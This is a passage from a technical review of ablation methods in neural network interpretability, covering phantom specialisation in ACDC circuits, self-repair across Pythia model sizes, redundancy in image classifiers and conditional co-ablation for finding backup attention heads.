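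So the reply helps with extreme specialists, because a unit that contributes nothing to B still scores 1 as long as some damage on A remains visible and noise is negligible. But a score of 1 doesn't show that a unit contributes nothing to B, since the network can compensate fully for losing its contribution. Most of the uncertainty is about units that contribute to both tasks in moderately different amounts, for which a score between −1 and 1 ought to be more informative than a label.

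Rankings can be unreliable too. Gong and colleagues ranked the heads of GPT-2 small, apart from the three name movers, by the effect of removing each one alone. A randomly chosen head from the eight known backups ranked above a randomly chosen other head about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for a random ordering. This is evidence against using single knockouts to find backups. It is weaker evidence against the argument from unequal importance, because the backups contribute fairly little while the name movers are in place, so a modest rank may be right for the intact model.

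### Specialisation that isn't there

A researcher could avoid ratios by finding the circuit for each of the two tasks, meaning the small part of the network that accounts for most of its performance on that task, and counting a component as specialised if it belongs to only one circuit. This method can make the opposite mistake to a single knockout, which can miss a component because another compensates for it. If two components are equivalent, a search for the smallest working circuit can keep one for the first task and the other for the second, so both wrongly count as specialised.

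In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) call the result phantom specialisation. They held the task fixed and varied only how common the words were. Each input had five tokens, then a target token, then ten distractors, then the first five tokens again, and the model had to produce the target. Copying requires the same procedure whether the words are common or rare, so a separate circuit for rare words would be surprising.

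They sorted whole-word tokens into four bands by their frequency in the training text and matched the bands for word length. A fifth set of inputs mixed the bands in proportion to their natural frequency. For each of these five conditions, they extracted three circuits from each of five Pythia models (70 million to 1.4 billion parameters), for a total of 75 circuits.

The extraction method, ACDC, tests the connections, or edges, between heads and MLP layers one at a time. It replaces the signal along an edge with the signal from a corrupted input and measures how much the model's output probabilities change. If the change is below a threshold, ACDC permanently removes the edge. In Pythia-1.4B, about 3% of the edges remained.

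Makou and colleagues measured overlap as the number of edges two circuits share divided by the total number of distinct edges across the two. They also tested each circuit on inputs from its own condition and from the others.

| Model | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Accuracy, own condition | Accuracy, other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 42% | 39% |
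| Pythia-160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 92% | 90% |
| Pythia-410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 96% | 95% |
| Pythia-1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 93% | 90% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 88% | 86% |

In every model, circuits from different frequency bands overlap less than circuits from the same band. The difference is statistically reliable, but frequency accounts for very little of the mismatch between circuits. In Pythia-1.4B, the circuits for common and rare words share little more than a third of their edges, but two circuits extracted from the same band differ almost as much. Circuits also work nearly as well on other bands as on their own. The low overlap alone could therefore be mistaken for evidence that the model handles common and rare words separately.

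Edges that appeared in at least three of the five conditions were enough to recover almost all of the circuits' accuracy in the four larger models. Makou and colleagues also bypassed the circuits and swapped the residual stream at the final position between two inputs. In the four larger models, the output followed the swapped-in target at least 94% of the time, and it made almost no difference whether the two inputs came from the same frequency band. The one real effect of frequency they found was that the model's prediction settled in later layers for rare words.

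### How pruning chooses between equivalent edges

When edges are redundant, which ones ACDC keeps can depend on the order in which it tests them. Suppose edges P and Q can each carry the information the network needs, and ACDC tests P first. Removing P changes almost nothing because Q is still there, so ACDC discards P. Q is then the only route left, and removing it would ruin the output, so ACDC keeps it. If ACDC had tested Q first, it would have kept P instead.

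Small differences between inputs can have the same effect as a change of order. Say the threshold is 0.0010. On common words, removing P changes the output by 0.0009, so ACDC discards P and then keeps Q. On rare words, removing P changes the output by 0.0011, so ACDC keeps P. It then tests Q, whose removal changes the output by 0.0009, and discards it. The two circuits share no edges, so P and Q look like perfect specialists for rare and common words, even though the intact network uses both edges on both kinds of word.

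A separate measure of importance supports this explanation. Makou and colleagues ranked the edges with a gradient-based method and checked where each fell relative to the cut-off for a circuit of the same size. Edges that appeared in every condition ranked well inside the cut-off. Depending on the model, between 59% and 84% of the edges that appeared in only one condition ranked beyond it, making them marginal choices that a small change could reverse.

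Makou and colleagues say that their results directly support both instability in the extraction and the existence of several equally good small circuits. They say the results are only consistent with the models containing several independent routes. To settle whether the models contain such routes, they would need to ablate several circuits in the same model.

### How interchangeable are the circuits?

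The averages in the table hide an imbalance. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits from the two lower-frequency bands reached 92% accuracy on the two higher-frequency bands, but circuits from the higher bands reached only 72% on the lower ones. Makou and colleagues attribute this to the lower-frequency circuits being larger and containing most of the edges in the others. That explanation is reasonable, and the imbalance reversed in four of the five models when they repeated the test on subject–verb agreement. Still, "interchangeable" is too strong a word for circuits whose accuracy is 20 points lower in one direction than in the other.

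Their main test of individual edges also needs careful interpretation. They started with the edges common to all five conditions (the common core), added what they call the band-specific edges from one condition, and measured the gain in accuracy. In Pythia-1.4B, the gain was 0.756 on the edges' own condition and 0.733 on the others, so 97% of it transferred. In the smaller models, between 81% and 96% transferred. But in all five models, the gain on the edges' own condition matches the entire gap in accuracy between the common core and the complete circuit. This suggests that they added all of the circuit's edges outside the core, some of which appear in two, three or four conditions. If so, the test repeats the comparison of whole circuits and doesn't isolate the edges that look most specialised.

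A small advantage of 0.016 to 0.029 accuracy points remained for the edges' own condition. It disappeared when Makou and colleagues used zero ablation instead of values from corrupted inputs, which they take as a sign that the ablation method had produced it. But under zero ablation, the added edges raised accuracy appreciably only in Pythia-160M. In the three larger models the gain was 0.004 or less, so an advantage could hardly have appeared there.

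### Would the method notice real specialisation?

Finding no functional difference means little if the method can't detect one, so Makou and colleagues built a case where they knew a difference existed. They trained ten small transformers, each with four layers of four attention heads, on a task with two rules. A cue at the start of the prompt indicated which rule to follow. Under one rule, the network had to find an earlier occurrence of a token in the prompt and copy the token after it. Under the other, it had to ignore the prompt and answer from a table it had memorised in training.

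Seven networks learned both rules. Before extracting any circuits, Makou and colleagues ablated whole groups of components in the last three layers. They used only the six networks in which removing all the attention heads in those layers impaired copying but spared the memorised answers, and removing the MLP layers did the reverse.

Circuits for the same rule overlapped by 0.789 on average and worked almost perfectly on one another's inputs. Circuits for different rules overlapped by 0.211, compared with 0.141 expected from their sizes. A circuit for one rule was right only 58% of the time on the other, where guessing would give 50% because each test compared the two rules' answers. Edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. The method can therefore detect a strong division of labour, at least where attention handles one job and MLP layers the other. But the networks were small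 and were included only if they passed a test for clear separation, so the control can't show that the method would detect a partial or naturally occurring division in a large model.

The main experiment could also have missed a very small advantage, because the test would reliably detect only advantages of at least 0.013 to 0.026 accuracy points, depending on the model. The experiment treated each edge as one item at all token positions, so it could miss cases in which common and rare words use the same edge at different positions. It also didn't examine features inside a component. On subject–verb agreement, the circuits again worked broadly across bands, and only Pythia-410M showed a reliable advantage (0.019) for a circuit's own band.

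Makou and colleagues compared edges, whereas a specialisation score usually describes a head, neuron or layer. Two circuits can use the same heads but connect them differently, so comparing whole heads might show less phantom specialisation. Their result still shows that belonging to only one circuit is poor evidence of specialisation until someone has tested each circuit on the other task.

### When the tasks really differ

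Testing circuits on one another's tasks can also reveal a division that their overlap doesn't show clearly. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) compared five tasks that test the rules of language (formal) with five that test its use (functional). Circuits for the two kinds of task overlapped little, but the overlap results didn't indicate a single region shared by all the language tasks. The evidence for a division was that circuits for formal tasks did better on other formal tasks than on functional ones, and the reverse held for functional circuits.

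Knockouts that have the same effect on two tasks may also involve partly different heads. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) describes a search for sets of attention heads whose removal produces a chosen impairment, such as a form of aphasia (language loss after brain damage). The researchers ran the search separately on two language tasks. Of 18 such sets, only one produced its target impairment on both tasks. Seven pairs of sets had heads in common, but removing only those heads, the obvious candidates for a shared cause, produced the impairment on neither task. The remaining heads may have compensated for the missing ones, or the impairment may require the removal of more heads.

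### Groups of neurons in image networks

Redundancy has a different effect when a group of units is removed together. Imagine that ten neurons in a layer of 100 all carry the same signal, and any one of them is enough. Removing one has no effect, but removing all ten destroys the signal. Removing ten neurons at random would probably leave most of the copies in place. The redundant group would therefore look far more important than the random one, even though its neurons may be unusual only in carrying the same signal.

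Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, faced this difficulty in image classifiers. They divided each network's neurons into clusters, using either the strength of the connections between neurons or the similarity of their activity. They then removed the part of each cluster that lay in a single layer and compared the damage with that from removing 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer. They measured the drop in overall accuracy and the gap in damage between the worst-hit and least-hit class of image. The gap comes closer to measuring specialisation, because removing a group that served one class should damage performance on that class much more than on others.

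Each network's summary score was the average of 2x / (x + μ) over its groups, where x is a group's damage and μ is the average damage for its random counterparts. Each group's value equals 1 + (x − μ) / (x + μ), which is the specialisation formula plus 1, with real and random groups in place of the two tasks. Like that formula, it depends only on the ratio of x to μ, not on how large the damage is. A second statistic measured whether unusually many groups ranked near the top when compared with their random counterparts.

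More clusters than expected were highly important for overall accuracy, but the typical cluster often wasn't. In one set of networks trained on small colour photographs, a few clusters mattered a great deal and many mattered less than random groups of neurons. The second statistic was 1.50, where chance would give 0.98, but the average comparison with random groups was 0.68, below the neutral value of 1.

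Hod and colleagues found little sign that the clusters specialised by class. In every network they tested this way, removing a cluster produced a smaller gap in damage between classes, on average, than removing a random group of neurons. Less total damage doesn't fully explain this, because in VGG-16, a larger network, removing a cluster did more total damage than removing random neurons but spread it more evenly over the classes. However, a single image could often excite a whole cluster strongly, so the clusters may handle visual features that many classes share.

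Hod and colleagues offered two checks against redundancy. The first compared clustering neurons by similar activity with clustering them by their connections. Activity-based clustering should pick up redundant neurons more readily, so if redundancy explained the results, the activity-based clusters should look more important. They did in small convolutional networks, but in VGG-16 the connection-based clusters looked more important. This counts against redundancy as the whole explanation but doesn't rule it out, because redundant neurons, as Hod and colleagues point out, tend to have similar weights as well as similar activity, so both methods may group them.

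For the second check, they trained networks without dropout or a penalty on large weights, expecting less redundancy. They report that importance and coherence were higher in many of these comparisons, which would be hard to explain if redundancy had produced the original results. But the paper's 16 values for removing neurons from these networks are the same, apart from one extra decimal place, as those it gives for a different experiment, in which they generated images to excite each cluster. This looks like a copying error, and it is unclear which experiment the values came from.

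The second check assumes that training without dropout and weight decay produces a network with fewer spare parts, which is also uncertain. Singh and colleagues found plenty of spare induction heads in a network trained without dropout, and weight decay helped to leave many neurons almost unused in the networks that Sager and colleagues trained. Hod and colleagues would have needed to measure redundancy directly in both sets of networks to know whether removing regularisation had changed it.

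Their random groups match the number of neurons and the layer, but not the size of the disturbance, since removing ten very active neurons changes the layer's output more than removing ten quiet ones. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) uses a stricter control for whole blocks of an image network. Its artificial disturbances have the same size and position as the real ablation but are unrelated to what the block computed. Comparison with this control showed that the compensation depended on the content of the missing block, not only on the size of the disturbance.

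## Can a small network's score be compared with a large model's?

Take two networks, each with six units that contribute 4, 3, 2, 1.5, 1 and 0.5 logits to the right answer. A researcher removes the units one at a time and counts a unit as important if removing it lowers the right answer's logit by at least 1. In the small network, nothing compensates for the missing unit. In the large one, later units compensate for 70% of every loss. The last column shows a variant of the large network in which that fraction depends on where the unit is.

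| Contribution in the intact network | Damage, nothing hidden | Damage, 70% hidden | Damage, 70% hidden for the top two units, 10% for the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.6 | 1.8 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.45 | 1.35 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.45 |
| Number of important units | 5 | 1 | 3 |

The researcher finds five important units in the small network and one in the large one, although the units contribute exactly the same amounts in both networks. The difference comes entirely from compensation, so it would be wrong to conclude that the large network concentrates its work in a single unit, or that it spreads the work so thinly that hardly any unit matters.

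A relative threshold removes this bias. If a unit counts as important when removing it causes at least a quarter of the largest damage caused by removing any unit in the same network, both networks have five important units. The ratio score for specialisation is also unaffected if the large network compensates for the same fraction of the damage on both tasks.

Redundancy in the small network can reverse the bias. Suppose each of its units has a duplicate that carries the same signal, and later units need only one copy. Knocking out any single unit then does no damage, so the small network has no important units, while the large network still has one. The character-matching network with eight induction heads comes close to this.

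The last column is harder to correct. In the Chinchilla model, compensation was strongest in the middle layers, so the column assumes that the top two units are there and the other four are near the end. Three units now pass the threshold, and the unit that contributes 2 looks more important than the one that contributes 4. The relative threshold doesn't help, because it would count all six.

### The parts of the network

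Algorithmic networks and language models differ in much more than size, and most of the other differences also affect knockouts. One obvious difference is the choice of unit to remove. The cleanest results for modular addition came from removing frequencies, whereas people who study language models usually remove heads or layers.

Removing the same number of heads from each model can still do quite different amounts of damage. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, studied the sentences about Mary and John in six Pythia models. They found 27 retrieval heads, which attend back to the names in the sentence, in the model with 1 billion parameters and 389 in the one with 12 billion. The ten strongest contributed between 1.3 and 3.7 logits in total, depending on the model.

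The number of later layers matters because only layers after the ablated part can compensate for it. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026), Patrawala, Feng and colleagues compared the vectors that successive layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven families of language models, neighbouring layers tended to add vectors that pointed in partly opposite directions, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2 (−1 means exactly opposite and 0 means at right angles). If the two vectors have the same length, the later layer cancels about a fifth of what the earlier one added.

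The later layer also adjusts its correction to the strength of the earlier layer's output, so removing the earlier layer should shrink the correction. This erasure can't happen in a one-layer network, which has no later layer. We can't convert the one-fifth into a hidden fraction because Patrawala and colleagues measured whole vectors rather than their effect on the answer's logit. They also found about one more correction per token for every 1,000 tokens of preceding text, while a problem in modular addition is three tokens long.

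Normalisation can make the two scores differ even if no other unit responds to the ablation. Nanda's addition network has no LayerNorm, but nearly all language models have some form of it. When Gupta and colleagues removed about 0.8 logits of direct effect, the final normalisation restored 15% of it in the smallest model, 1% in the 6.9-billion-parameter model and 6% in the largest. Rushing and Nanda suggest freezing the normalisation during an ablation, which would remove this difference.

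### The training

Language models learn from far more varied data than algorithmic networks, which could affect how much they compensate. In *Hierarchical Latent Structures in Data Generation Process Unify Mechanistic Phenomena across Scale*, Rohweder, Dutta and Gurevych (2026) tested the effect of data by training identical small transformers on two kinds of artificial sequence. In the hierarchical kind, one hidden variable influenced every segment, so several segments carried separate evidence about it. The network needed that evidence to predict certain tokens well. The flat kind had no such variable but was otherwise statistically similar.

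They then zeroed single heads and measured how much more strongly later layers supported the correct token. The rise was substantial in the networks trained on hierarchical data and close to zero in the others. The difference was weaker when they removed whole layers, and it was not significant after correcting for the number of tests. So two networks of the same size can compensate differently because of their training data, at least when single heads are removed. Modular addition looks more like the non-hierarchical data, because each number appears once and the answer depends on both, so the network has no second source of evidence to fall back on.

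The effect of regularisation is less clear. GPT-2 and Phi were the two families without systematic correction between neighbouring layers, and Patrawala and colleagues suggest that dropout may be the reason. But compensation in GPT-2 small still hid 89% of the name movers' direct effect, so a model can evidently compensate for a lot of damage without this kind of correction.

The length of training also matters. OLMo 7B, a language model with public training checkpoints, showed no consistent correction between neighbouring layers 5% of the way through training. Consistent correction had begun to appear by 21% and then spread to more layers. Knockouts at different stages could therefore give different results for the same model, as they did for the addition network.

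### The measurement

The same damage can look very different depending on a network's baseline loss. Nanda's addition network had a loss of 2.4 × 10⁻⁷. If an ablation lowers the right answer's logit by 0.5, the loss rises to about 4.0 × 10⁻⁷. A language model that gives the right token a probability of 50% has a loss of 0.69, and the same drop in the logit raises it to 0.97.

The addition network's loss rises by 65%, compared with 41% for the language model, but the language model's loss rises almost two million times as much in absolute terms. A researcher could therefore make either network look more fragile by reporting only the relative or only the absolute increase.

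The same type of ablation may also have different effects in the two networks. Ahmad and colleagues showed that zero, mean and resample ablation each remove an uncontrolled amount of a unit's signal. Resampling has a further difficulty in modular addition, because the replacement output comes from another valid problem and can support that problem's answer. In a language model, an output from unrelated text usually contributes almost nothing to the token in question.

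Using zero ablation everywhere wouldn't guarantee equal treatment either. Rushing and Nanda found that zeroing one head in the last layer of GPT-2 small changed the final divisor much more than the other two methods did. Ablating another head in the same layer changed the divisor by similar amounts under all three methods.

Accuracy would be a poor outcome measure for this comparison. In the six Pythia models, the right name led the wrong one by an average margin of about 4 to 5 logits. Reducing that margin by half a logit would change few answers at any model size, so the six models would probably look equally robust by accuracy, even though the margin shows large differences between them.

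### Do wider networks have more spare units?

A more direct way to study size is to change it while keeping the kind of network the same. Casper, Boix and colleagues (2021), in *Frivolous Units*, trained image classifiers and simple MLPs at widths from a quarter to four times normal. They counted two kinds of spare unit, prunable and redundant. They estimated the number of prunable units by removing random sets of increasing size to see how many units the network could lose before 20% of its labels changed. They calculated the number of redundant units as the number they could reconstruct from combinations of the others in the same layer, with a tolerance of 5% of the variance.

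The two counts can disagree. Suppose two units carry the same signal, which is 1 on some input, and their output weights are 5 and −4, so together they contribute 1. Removing the first unit changes the contribution to −4, although the remaining unit still carries all the information. A knockout would therefore make the first unit look indispensable even though it is redundant. Casper and colleagues construct networks like this to show that redundant units need not be prunable.

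They then measured how fast each count grew when the width doubled. If 40 of 100 units are spare and doubling the width multiplies that number by 2.5, the wider network has 100 spare units out of 200. The spare share rises from 40% to 50%, and the number of units the network needs rises from 60 to 100.

Both counts more than doubled on average in nearly every type of network tested. The exceptions were redundancy in Inception-v3 and prunability in ResNet56 when it had learned random labels. In untrained networks both counts should exactly double, so training produces the excess. Dropout, weight decay and data augmentation had only modest effects on the trend. Changing the scale of the starting weights had a larger effect, shifting the balance between prunable and redundant units.

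The direction of the trend with size depends on the score. A wider network needs a smaller share of its units, which makes it look less dependent on its parts, but it needs a larger number of them. Casper and colleagues removed many units at random instead of one at a time, and they let later layers respond. Their count of prunable units can therefore include self-repair as well as redundancy, and it doesn't give a hidden fraction. They varied width rather than depth and found no consistent relationship between a layer's depth and its spare units.

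### Does the hidden fraction grow with model size?

Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in models of several sizes but didn't describe a trend with size. They didn't design their plots to reveal one, because they didn't match the amount of direct effect removed across models and used less text for some models than for others.

Gupta and colleagues matched the amount of direct contribution they removed from each model. They used the Pythia models, which suit this comparison because they were trained on the same data in the same order. For each model, they ranked the retrieval heads by direct contribution to the margin between the two names, then zeroed heads until they had removed a set amount. If zeroing whole heads couldn't get close enough to that amount, they scaled down the last head instead of zeroing it. They chose the settings on 1,000 sentences and measured the results on 2,000 others.

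The table gives the results in logits, with the hidden fraction calculated from the first two columns of figures. "Suppression released" is the change in the contribution of two heads that normally lower the correct name's logit. "Other heads" is the total change in all remaining attention heads. MLP layers and normalisation account for the rest.

| Pythia model | Direct effect removed | Damage | Hidden fraction | Suppression released | Other heads |
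|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 108% | 0.58 | 0.17 |
| 1B | 0.80 | −0.23 | 128% | −0.05 | 1.11 |
| 1.4B | 0.76 | −0.03 | 104% | 0.00 | 0.75 |
| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.48 | 46% | 0.17 | 0.09 |
| 6.9B | 0.83 | 0.56 | 32% | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| 12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 32% | 0.08 | 0.07 |

In the three smallest models, removing useful heads slightly raised the average margin, so anyone relying on a knockout study would have concluded that those heads did nothing or hurt performance. In the two largest models, compensation hid only about a third of the loss. On this task, compensation hid less of the loss in larger language models, though we might guess the opposite from comparing a clean one-layer network with a messy language model.

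The change looks more like a step between 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters than a steady decline. But each size has only one training run, and the error estimates cover variation between sentences, not between runs. Another run of the 1.4-billion model might have scored more like the 2.8-billion model.

Gupta and colleagues found an effect in the same direction when they damaged the heads in other ways. The next table compares the smallest and largest Pythia models under each method. Quantisation here means rounding the heads' weights to 4-bit values, which weakens the heads without switching them off.

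| Type of damage | Hidden in 410M | Hidden in 12B |
|---|---|---|
| Ablation that removes 0.5 logits | 110% | 24% |
| Ablation that removes about 0.8 logits | 108% | 32% |
| Ablation of the ten strongest heads | 80% | 29% |
| 4-bit quantisation | 45% | 9% |

In the OPT family of language models, the fraction hidden under quantisation fell from 59% at 125 million parameters to 2% at 6.7 billion. When the researchers zeroed half of all the heads, repair fell with size if they chose sets that included many of the strongest retrieval heads, but showed no steady trend if they chose sets at random.

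The direction is fairly consistent, but the values vary. The hidden fraction for the smallest Pythia model ranges from 45% to 110%, depending on the type and amount of damage. A hidden fraction for Pythia-410M is therefore meaningless unless the researcher also describes the damage.

The reason for the decline is also unclear. Gupta and colleagues point to two sources. Suppression removed about 25% of the intact margin in the smallest model but only 5% in the largest, so the largest had less to release, and the other heads also compensated for less of the loss. But in the first table, released suppression accounts for more than half of the repair only in the smallest model. At 1 and 1.4 billion parameters it contributed nothing, and other heads compensated for the entire loss. Different mechanisms can apparently mask similar amounts of damage in models from the same family, trained on the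 same data.

The larger models still compensate. In the 12-billion model, the researchers took 34 of the heads that responded most helpfully and held them at their normal output, so that they couldn't respond. The damage rose by 0.30 logits, although the net response of all the other heads had been only 0.07. When the researchers also held the suppression heads, the damage reached 1.02, more than the 0.85 they had removed. Gupta and colleagues suggest that helpful and harmful responses partly cancel in large models, but they haven't tested this. If they're right, the hidden fraction can be modest even when heads respond substantially in both directions.

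We shouldn't extend the trend to much smaller networks or to other tasks. All of these results come from sentences that follow 30 templates. The 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model compensated for about 70% of the loss at its middle layers, more than twice the figure for Pythia-6.9B, but that experiment removed whole layers and tested factual recall. The Pythia results do show that a larger language model doesn't necessarily compensate for more of the damage. The contrast with algorithmic networks is probably due in large part to differences other than size.

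### What a fair comparison would need

No published study seems to apply one knockout score to both an algorithmic network and a large language model and correct it for hidden damage. Rohweder and colleagues come close to using one measure for both. Besides their toy networks, they trained larger transformers on artificial text and compared them with OLMo-1B, a language model trained on natural text. A transformer trained on sentences from an artificial grammar compensated more than OLMo-1B, while one trained on text without hierarchy didn't compensate.

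However, they measured compensation, not specialisation. Their score is also how much support for the correct token rises, not the share of the removed support that this rise replaces. A network with larger logits can therefore score higher while compensating for a smaller share of what the ablation removed. Gupta and colleagues calculate this share, but only for language models and a single task.

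A fair comparison would start with a task that both networks can do, with the same set of possible answers. Copying a token from earlier in the input would work, since two-layer networks can learn it and language models do it routinely. A specialisation score also needs a second task. Recalling memorised answers is a candidate, because Makou and colleagues trained four-layer networks that learned both tasks.

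The networks should also be about equally good at the task. Gupta and colleagues' six Pythia models met this condition, since they all ranked the right name first at least 99% of the time and by similar margins. Nanda's addition network would be a bad match for them. Its loss implies that the right answer beats each wrong answer by about 20 logits, if the wrong answers are equally likely. Removing half a logit would reduce that margin by 2.5%, compared with about 12% in a typical Pythia model.

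Both networks need enough layers after the ablated units for compensation to be possible. The researcher should use the same kind of unit in both and match the units by how much they contribute rather than by how many there are. Measuring the match again on new data is worthwhile because it may not hold there. In the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model, the direct effect removed from the new sentences was 12% below its target.

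Researchers should also choose replacement values by the same method in each network and check that the method removes a similar amount of the signal from each. A second run with the normalisation frozen would show how much of any remaining difference comes from its divisor.

The researcher would then report the direct effect, the damage and the hidden fraction for each task beside the score. If compensation in the language model hid 90% of the damage on task A and none on task B, units could score −0.43 in that model and 0.60 in the small network even though they contributed to the tasks in the same proportions.

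Dividing the damage by the share that remains visible, to correct the score for the hidden fraction, only gives back the unit's direct effect. With damage of 1.2 and a hidden fraction of 70%, the corrected score is 1.2 / 0.3 = 4, which is the direct effect the researcher had to measure to calculate the hidden fraction. The corrected score would therefore contain no information from the knockout. It would also be too high if a later unit was already cancelling part of the output in the intact network.

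The hidden fraction also doesn't detect redundancy, so the comparison would need joint ablations in both networks. Even a carefully matched comparison of one small network with one language model wouldn't show that size caused a difference between them. Testing the effect of size would require training a series of networks on the same data, varying width and depth separately, with several runs at each size.

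## Which measurements can detect what a single knockout misses?

If two units can each do a job alone, a researcher has to remove both to see the loss. The difference between the joint damage and the sum of the two single damages is the interaction between the units:

interaction of A and B = damage without both − damage without A − damage without B

The table shows three toy networks, with damage in logits.

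| How A and B contribute | Without A | Without B | Without both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each adds 3 by itself | 3 | 3 | 6 | 0 |
| Either one is enough to add 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | +3 |
| Both are needed to add 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | −3 |

Single knockouts miss the loss in the second network and count it twice in the third.

Ablating pairs of units isn't always enough. Suppose B adds 3 logits whenever at least one of two other units is missing. B's interaction with each of them is +3, so adding the two interactions predicts that removing B lowers the output by 6 logits once both are gone. The actual drop is 3, because the three units together have an interaction of −3.

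Testing every combination soon becomes impractical. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 triples. Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 heads, which form about 524,000 pairs and 178 million triples. Gong and colleagues ran roughly 2,000 ablations of that model, each on 48 prompts, in six minutes on one GPU. At that speed, testing all the pairs would take about a day, and testing all the triples would take about a year.

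### Removing the main units first

Conditional co-ablation, the method that Gong and colleagues propose, avoids most of this search. The researcher supplies a set of units already known to matter for a task, the primary set, and looks for other units that matter more once that set is missing:

1. Run the intact network and record its logits.
2. Ablate each candidate alone and record how the logits change.
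3. Ablate the whole primary set and record the new logits.
4. With the primary set still ablated, ablate each candidate again and record the change from step 3.
5. Convert each change into a size, subtract the size in step 2 from the size in step 4, and rank the candidates by this growth.

The size takes in every token in the vocabulary as well as the right answer:

size = sum over tokens of p × (v − v̄)²

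Here v is the change in a token's logit, p is the probability that the intact network gives the token, and v̄ is the average change weighted by those probabilities. If every logit shifts by the same amount, the size is 0, as it should be, because the probabilities stay the same.

Suppose unit A adds 3 to the right answer's logit, and unit B adds 3 only when A is missing. The intact network gives the right answer a probability of 0.9 and the only other answer 0.1. Ablating B alone changes nothing, so the first size is 0. With A gone, ablating B lowers the right answer's logit by 3, so the second size is 0.9 × 0.3² + 0.1 × 2.7² = 0.81, and B's growth is 0.81. An irrelevant unit, N, has a growth of 0 because ablating it never changes anything.

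Gong and colleagues use a network like this to prove that a dormant backup can look identical to an irrelevant unit. The answer's logit contains the term

3 × [q + (1 − q) × b]

where q is 1 if A is working and 0 if it isn't, and b is B's activation. In the intact network q is 1, so b is multiplied by zero. If B and N both have an activation of 1, they match on everything we can measure about each of them separately. They have the same activation, ablating either one does nothing, and slightly changing either activation does nothing. Any score based on these facts has to give B and N the same value. Once A is gone, q is 0 and the term becomes 3b, so B matters and N still doesn't.

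The proof assumes that the unit is perfectly dormant and that each score is computed from one unit alone. But the backup name movers in GPT-2 small already contribute a little in the intact model, and a score that compares units might find them without any ablation.

Conditional co-ablation also takes fairly little compute. With three primary heads and 141 candidates in GPT-2 small, it needs 283 runs over the prompts, plus one with the network intact. Measuring each candidate's interaction with each primary head separately would take 567 runs, plus the intact one, and would leave out interactions among three or more heads. Step 4 includes both the pairwise and the higher-order interactions, but only as a sum, so a positive interaction can cancel a negative one.

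### How well does it find known backups?

Gong and colleagues tested the method on the sentences about Mary and John, with the three name movers as the primary set. They report ROC-AUC, the probability that the method ranks a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen other head. Random ranking would give 0.5.

| How the heads are ranked | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|
| Effect of a single knockout in the intact model | 0.603 |
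| Best gradient-based score in the intact model | 0.665 |
| Effect of a knockout after removing the name movers | 0.758 |
| Conditional co-ablation | 0.941 |
| Similarity of activity to the name movers in the intact model | 0.93 |
| Rise in direct effect after removing the name movers | 0.971 |

Without the subtraction, heads that were already important before the name movers were removed also rank highly, and the figure is only 0.758.

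The last two rows make the result less impressive. Ranking heads by how closely their activity follows the name movers' does almost as well and needs no knockouts. But it succeeds partly by ranking late heads above early ones, and all eight backups are in the last three layers. Among heads in those layers, it scores 0.776, compared with 0.909 for conditional co-ablation. The rise in direct effect does best, but Wang and colleagues identified the backups in much the same way, so the labels are biased in its favour.

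To check whether the labels were the problem, Gong and colleagues made a second list of five dormant heads using only measurements from the intact model. On this list, conditional co-ablation scored 0.983 and single knockouts scored 0.444. The rise in direct effect scored 0.985, so this simpler measurement did just as well without the advantage of the labels. Unlike conditional co-ablation, though, it requires the researcher to specify the right and wrong answers.

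The choice of primary set also matters. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in damage, disturbance to the output and depth. Using these as the primary set gave an average score of about 0.40, slightly worse than chance, so the score depends on which heads are missing and not just on how badly the model is disturbed. A single name mover as the primary set gave 0.94. Adding four unrelated heads to the three name movers reduced the score to 0.74, so a researcher who is unsure about a head should probably leave it out.

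Only eight of the 141 candidates are known backups, so even with a ROC-AUC of 0.941, the top of the ranking includes many other heads. Four of the top eight heads were backups, and about six of the top 20. One reason may be that the size is a squared quantity. In the two-answer example, a head whose effect grows from 1 logit to 2 gains 0.27 in size, more than the 0.20 gained by a dormant head whose effect grows from 0 to 1.5. Dividing the two sizes instead of subtracting them put all eight backups in the top 20. Gong and colleagues still prefer subtraction, partly because the ratio is unstable when the first size is close to zero.

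They also tested whether the selected heads fill a gap in the known circuit. They replaced every head outside the circuit with its average, then measured how much removing the name movers changed the margin between the two names. The incompleteness is the difference between this change and the change in the full model. It was 0.47 without the backups, 0.24 with the method's top eight heads added, and 0.50 with random heads added instead.

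However, the ranking without subtraction reduced incompleteness further, to 0.18, although only one of its top eight heads was a known backup. Low incompleteness is therefore weak evidence that a method has found the right heads. In another test, Gong and colleagues compared removing the name movers and the eight selected heads with removing the name movers and the known backups. The margins differed by 0.99 logits on average, against 1.24 for random heads. They call this a close match, which seems generous when the intact model's margin is 2.57. The output probabilities, though, matched considerably better than with random heads.

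### Does it work in other models?

The copying tests on eight other models used the four strongest induction heads as the primary set. None of these models has a documented list of backups, so Gong and colleagues could only measure the damage from removing the selected heads along with the primary set.

In all eight models, heads chosen by conditional co-ablation and by single knockouts both did more damage than random heads. Averaged over model families, total damage was 6.7 times that of the random choice for conditional co-ablation, 4.2 times for single knockouts, and 6.9 times for a gradient-based score from the intact model. Single knockouts chose more damaging heads than conditional co-ablation in three of the eight models. These tests show that conditional co-ablation finds heads that matter for copying, but not that finding them requires removing the primary set first.

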